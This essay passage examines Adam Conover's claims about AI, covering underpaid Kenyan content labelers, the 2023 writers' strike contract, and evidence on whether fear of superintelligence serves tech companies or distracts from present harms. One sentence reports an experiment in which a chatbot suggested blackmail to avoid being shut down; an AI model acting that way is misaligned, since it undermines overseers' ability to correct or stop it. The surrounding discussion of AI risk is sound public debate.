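The best-known case of hidden data work became public a few months before the video. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, to help build a filter that would keep ChatGPT from producing toxic text. Training the filter required labeled examples, so in late 2021 and early 2022 about three dozen workers in Nairobi read and sorted passages describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide.

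Sama paid the labelers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so the labelers took home between 11% and 16% of the price. Sama said the $12.50 also covered its buildings, managers and other costs, and that some workers could earn up to $3.74. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of abuse. Sama offered counseling, but workers said the sessions were rare and did not help. Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

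This arrangement differed from Nate's because the labelers did not secretly type ChatGPT's answers, and the finished chatbot ran without them. Customers did not know that making the chatbot more polite had required people to read such things for a living. The workers agreed to the job and received the wage, so "stealing" is also the wrong word. Their complaint is that the wage was tiny and the work harmed them, which calls for better pay, shorter exposure and proper medical care. Nor does one contract represent the whole industry. AI companies have since hired doctors, lawyers and programmers at far higher rates to write and grade answers.

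### The writers' strike

Conover could act against undercutting in his own trade because he was on the Writers Guild's negotiating committee in 2023, when it bargained with the studios for about 11,500 film and television writers. The guild asked the studios to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts, serving as source material for them, or being trained on its members' scripts. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers began a 148-day strike on May 2, a few weeks after "A.I. is B.S." came out.

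The writers won most of what they wanted on the use of AI. Under the 2023 contract, AI cannot count as a writer, and nothing it produces counts as source material. A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. A studio must tell a writer if any material it provides is AI-generated.

The rule on source material protects writers' pay. Without it, a studio could have a chatbot produce a bad script, call that the original, and hire a writer to "rewrite" it. A rewrite has a much lower minimum fee than a new screenplay, and the writer could also lose part of the credit, which affects payments when the film is shown again. Under the contract, the writer who fixes the chatbot's script gets the fee and credit of a first writer.

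The guild did not win the ban it sought on using writers' scripts to train AI. The contract, which ran until May 1, 2026, only preserved its right to argue that such training breaks the agreement or the law. Conover called the writers' and actors' strikes "unbelievably successful". That seems fair on the use of AI, but less so on the copying of scripts, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of "stealing".

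### Can a useless tool threaten a job?

Some viewers saw a contradiction between Conover's claim in the video that chatbots barely work and his decision to help lead a strike over them. They reasoned that a studio gains nothing by replacing a good writer with a useless machine, so either the machines work or the writers had nothing to fear.

The usual reply is that an employer will accept a worse substitute if it is cheap enough. Suppose a studio pays a writer $60,000 for a script that is worth $100,000 to it, which leaves the studio $40,000 ahead. If a chatbot can produce a script worth $50,000 for almost nothing, the studio would come out $50,000 ahead by using the chatbot, so it will not pay the writer more than $50,000. She has to take a cut of at least $10,000 to keep the job, even though her script is worth twice as much as the chatbot's.

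By the same calculation, the objection is right if the chatbot's script is worth nothing, because the most the studio would pay the writer is still $100,000 and she has lost no bargaining power. So the reply works only if the tool is bad but still has some use. Conover's phrase "a worse version of things we already have" is compatible with the strike, but "barely functional" comes close to conceding the objection.

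A tool that does not work can still do damage if managers believe in it or pretend to. Emily Bender told KQED that AI gives companies "a very useful excuse for doing layoffs" that they may already have wanted. But this threat weakens over time, because a studio that fires its writers and gets unusable scripts will have to hire writers again, though perhaps not the same ones or at the same pay.

As AI tools improve, writers have more to fear, and Conover's reply explains less of the threat. When the chatbot's script is worth $95,000, it is no longer a poor substitute, and the most the studio will pay for the human one is $5,000. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the freelance projects at least as well as a professional, and on those the client loses no quality by choosing the machine. The reply still applies to the other 59%, where the machine's work is worse but may be cheap enough to lower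 what a freelancer can charge.

Screenwriting is not among those projects, and studios have a further reason to keep people involved. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work with no human author cannot be copyrighted, so a studio could not stop others from copying a script that a machine wrote alone. That raises the value of a human writer even if the machine's dialogue is just as good. The ruling does not establish how many writers a studio needs or how much of the script they have to write.

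## Is fear of superintelligence a distraction that serves tech companies?

Conover argues that tech companies are the source of the fear of superintelligence, and that they profit from it because a machine that might take over the world sounds more valuable than one that writes passable emails. He also argues that the fear draws attention away from present harms, and concludes that people can dismiss it. His "tech bro fantasy" line covers most of this argument, and "bullshit" covers the conclusion.

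No prominent AI-risk commentator seems to have replied to the video itself, but several have replied to its argument, which other critics were already making when the video came out.

### The pause letter and "criti-hype"

At the end of March 2023, Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper objected to the open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause, which cited their paper in its first footnote. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement at length. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it dangerous to be distracted by fantasies of utopia or apocalypse, and wanted attention on the companies' exploitative practices and growing power.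 In the summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

The letter called on tech companies to stop their most important work, which makes it an odd target for the charge of helping them. A passage in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Elon Musk's signature is a better reason for suspicion. He had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and in March 2023, before the letter appeared, he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people saw a plot to slow Musk's competitors. The institute also pointed to a page on which it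 acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers.

The idea that alarm can work as advertising already had a name, "criti-hype", which Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product but treats them as bad news instead of good. For instance, a critic who warns that Facebook can control people's minds is telling advertisers the same thing Facebook's sales staff tell them. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies this to OpenAI, asking what could appeal more to investors than a machine that might become superintelligent.

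The idea of criti-hype is a useful warning for critics, but it only works against false claims. Someone who warns that a new opioid is extraordinarily strong repeats the maker's pitch, but may be right. Warnings about present harms can also be criti-hype. For example, a campaigner who says that deepfakes can make anybody believe anything also promotes the software.

Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that the real threat of AI was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They still held this view in May 2026, when they mocked Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk as doomerism. But Sanders has spent his career attacking large corporations, so his worry about existential risk makes it harder to attribute that worry to the companies.

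### Where the fear comes from

Tech executives certainly helped spread the fear of superintelligence. On May 30, 2023, soon after the video, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports more than 350 other signers. One was Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers.

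The fear is older than the companies, though. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could keep improving its own intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who dislikes doom talk about as much as Conover does, covers the years between in *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking* (2026). He traces doom talk to the "rationalists", a loose movement of the 2000s, popular with Bay Area engineers, whose members tried to correct for biases in human thinking. Some of them worried that people ignore rare disasters, so they compared dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do. By that measure, an asteroid strike or a superintelligent machine could matter as much as a hurricane.

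Newport says OpenAI began as a nonprofit for people worried about superintelligence, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not worried enough. He doubts that the companies' leaders were scheming to attract investment. His own theory is that they "just kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking". If he is right, Conover has the order backward, because people who already had the fear started the companies. It would also mean that the founders, their donors and some of the campaigners against them come from one small circle, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to.

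Most people see very little AI doom content on their phones. In Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, the political scientist Andy Hall found that existential risk made up 8% of the content that resisted AI on TikTok and YouTube, weighted by views, while creative theft made up 22%. Since videos that adopt AI outnumber those that resist it by about three to one, doom makes up roughly 2% of the total. Many of the most popular doom videos were clips of Hinton or summaries of what famous AI figures think. But one of Hall's examples, a TikTok about what could happen if Anthropic's Mythos model fell into the wrong hands, fits Conover's description because it turned the company's own warning into free publicity.

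Conover is right that people market doom, but many of them want to stop the companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes nonprofits recruiting online creators to warn about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects. ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on a single video it paid someone else to make. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then drew 10 million views.

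In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. This fear is hard to explain as marketing, because a company earns nothing from customers on a model it is afraid to sell, and an executive who invents a scare for the public doesn't need to convince his own engineers. Still, a leak about overwhelming power can make a company look impressive, and this one came five days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The report is good evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right.

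### Who gains from it

Newport calls the usual explanation, that fear attracts investors, "partly true". If one company is going to do all the world's work, investors will want to own it. He notes that Anthropic reached a trillion-dollar valuation after presenting Mythos as a danger to cybersecurity. That is weak evidence that fear raised the valuation, because investors might have paid as much for a company whose model was just very good.

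He mainly argues that the talk hurt the companies. He asks his listeners to imagine the head of Pfizer announcing a pill for psoriasis and adding that it will probably turn much of the population into zombies. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, the reverse of a year earlier. Newport suspects that bankers preparing the companies' share offerings told them to stop talking this way. Around the start of May, Altman wrote that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong", and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia called scaring people about existential threats or mass unemployment "ridiculous".

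Much of Newport's evidence concerns jobs, which makes it less useful against Conover than it looks. An employer may well pay for a machine that replaces his staff, so a warning about unemployment can also advertise the product. A warning about extinction lacks that appeal because no customer wants to go extinct. Newport also concluded too early that the industry's alarmism was subsiding. In late June he was still urging the industry to stop frightening people, in Iowa PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026).

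Political spending is clearer evidence, because it shows what companies will pay for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors attack AI-safety advocates as "doomers" who hold back American progress. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. Companies usually wouldn't fund attacks on a message that helped them sell their products, so by 2026 the claim that fear is good for business looks wrong for most of the industry.

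Anthropic is a harder case because the same political groups accuse the doomers of promoting rules that would favor the company, and two of its early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also among the largest donors to the AI-safety movement. Anthropic says that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, organized a protest against it. The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*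 (2026) fairly calls the signers a rare coalition. They include Tegmark and Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long mocked that idea.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering went ahead, raising more than $81 billion and valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. Years of warnings evidently did not scare investors off, although the price doesn't show whether the warnings attracted them. The signers' complaint is close to Conover's, except that they think Anthropic sells the promise that a dangerous technology is in careful hands. That promise is worth something only if people believe in the danger, so a company in that position can gain from fear. But the accusers are largely the same people whom Conover's argument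 treats as the companies' helpers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns on AI risk, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he told the *Inquirer* that many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies".

### Does it draw attention from present harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from its popular versions. In their reconstruction, talk of extinction crowds out work on present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to focus laws on the future too.

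The paper finds little support for any of it. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their industries' risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. The paper concedes some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check what happened to the California bills.

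The paper relies partly on figures that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, collected in late 2023, when the distraction argument was most popular. He found that critics such as Bender were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast after AI doom made headlines as before. Ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered catastrophe-related subjects. This evidence is now dated, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

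One of Grunewald's results favors Conover, and it concerns copyright, one of his main complaints. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. But Grunewald considers the statistical model behind this result unreliable, and most other topics showed no clear effect.

An experiment can get closer to cause and effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online surveys in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They assigned people to read five short news items about AI catastrophe, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent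 between groups. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

The catastrophe items raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first survey and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be due to chance. One result from the second survey suggested distraction: people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and the third and largest survey did not replicate it. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

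The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It can't test whether fear of superintelligence distracts institutions, which is the version of the argument that matters most to campaigners. A respondent can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a legislature has limited time. Hoes worded her conclusion carefully, telling the University of Zurich that the debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

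If tech companies did design the fear of superintelligence as a distraction, they chose a poor one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who want the public to take AI risk seriously, so they had no reason to want to find that extinction messages fell short.

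The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, arguing that one worry about AI usually feeds another. The small rise that Hoes and Gilardi found in their first survey is consistent with this, but it's thin support for a general rule. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit devoted to fairness in AI, described a different danger to the *Inquirer*, one that neither search data nor a headline experiment would detect. She says money pouring into the rival camps has polarized the field, so that politicians are for or against "AI safety" as a whole and civil rights get too little attention.

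Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, thinks the quarrel is really about group status. He argues that nobody says complaints about incompetent police distract from complaints about corrupt police, because the same people tend to make both, but in AI the different complaints come from different people. In his view, admitting that extinction is a real risk means admitting that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning of it for decades, was right and Gebru was wrong, which gives Yudkowsky's side more of a hearing on everything else.

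A reader objected that this makes the critics sound petty, when they simply think the risk is absurd. If reporters kept asking a police reformer about officers possessed by demons, she would rightly call the subject a distraction. The objection is fair to the critics, but the reformer can dismiss the subject because she already knows there are no demons. Calling extinction a distraction likewise assumes that the risk is negligible, so it can't also be a reason to believe that.

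### What a motive can show

A locksmith who tells you that your front door is easy to break open may want to sell you a new lock, but he may still be right, and you can find out by examining the door. Conover skips that examination in his last step. Applied consistently, his reasoning would also discredit the distraction argument, because Nick Clegg made a version of it while he was Meta's president of global affairs and the company had good reason to fear new rules on advanced AI.

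*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) answers a *Nature* editorial that had accused people who warn of extinction of helping tech firms. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, says that anyone managing a new risk should disregard attacks on the motives of those who warn of it, unless the attacks bear on their credibility. He judges the remaining concerns by the rule in his title, that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough upper limit for a danger to the whole species.

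In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. That is 500,000 times Price's limit, so even if the researchers exaggerated a thousandfold, the risk would still be far too large to ignore. But the 5% is an opinion, while the aviation figure comes from counting crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Price's rule can show that the risk deserves serious study, but it gives no reason to trust the people who estimate that risk, and Conover doesn't trust them.

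An executive's profit motive can make his warning about AI worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous, and an executive who profits from the warning would give it with 90% probability whether or not the danger is real. Hearing him should leave you at 10%. Now suppose an engineer would give the warning with 90% probability if the danger is real but only 10% if it isn't, because she could lose her job for speaking up. Her warning should move you to 50%, because a true warning (0.1 × 0.9) and a false one (0.9 × 0.1) are equally likely. Conover would need evidence about the machines to get from 10% to "bullshit".

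Real speakers fall between these two. Altman's warnings and his later reassurances both deserve heavy skepticism, since he had something to sell each time. Hinton gave up a position at Google before he spoke, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares rather than sign a promise not to criticize the company. Their warnings are therefore much less likely than a chief executive's to be a sales pitch, though sincere people can still be badly mistaken.
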